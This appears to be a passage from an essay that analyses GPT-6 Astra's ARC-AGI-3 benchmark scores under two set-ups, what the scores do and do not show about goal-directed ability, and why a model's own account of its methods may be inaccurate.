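All of these agents received a goal in words or through an edit. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, the agent gets no instructions or stated objective (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It has to experiment, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to get there. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI models scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

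That changed within six months. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports tests with two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, adapted to OpenAI's models, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with the adapted one. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

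With the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, so it did not succeed by trying everything. The human comparison group came from about 500 members of the public whom the foundation had tested.

GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in the one that gave it access to its own earlier reasoning, with the same weights and the same "high" level of reasoning effort in both. Someone who had run only the standard test might have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability to solve many of these games.

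These scores are strong evidence that one model can reach goals in many unfamiliar environments without retraining. ARC Prize measured them on games it does not fully publish, so OpenAI is unlikely to have trained the model to reach those winning positions. But OpenAI may have trained it on other games with unstated goals, including the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Working out how to win could therefore be a familiar goal for the model, even when every position in the game is new. The games are also simpler than most real tasks, because the same action always has the same effect and each game has a definite end.

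The agent also reached the goals the games' designers had set, which is different from reaching any state that someone else picks. Researchers could test for this broader ability by letting the agent learn a game and then asking for something the game never rewards, such as leaving every piece in the left half of the board. They could choose fifty such positions in advance and count how many the agent reaches. A model that can win these games would probably do well, but the published scores don't measure this ability.

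We also can't identify the mechanism from the scores. GPT-6 Astra's notes list objects, rules and planned sequences of moves in a compact code, which suggests that it used an explicit model of the game. But a language model's account of its own methods can be wrong. In the Anthropic study, Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had added two numbers by carrying the one. Its activations showed that it had instead estimated the size of the answer and worked out the last digit separately, then combined the two.

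In one set-up, ARC Prize also gave GPT-6 Astra a place to write and run programs, which made its search visible. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a maze solver, then added programs for fighting and for predicting the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened. An engineer could probably retarget the maze solver by changing the destination in its code, as with AlphaZero's search program, but this search ran outside the network. Without such tools, the model might search step by step in its written reasoning, search within its activations, or recognise a situation and recall what usually works there, and any of these could produce the same score.
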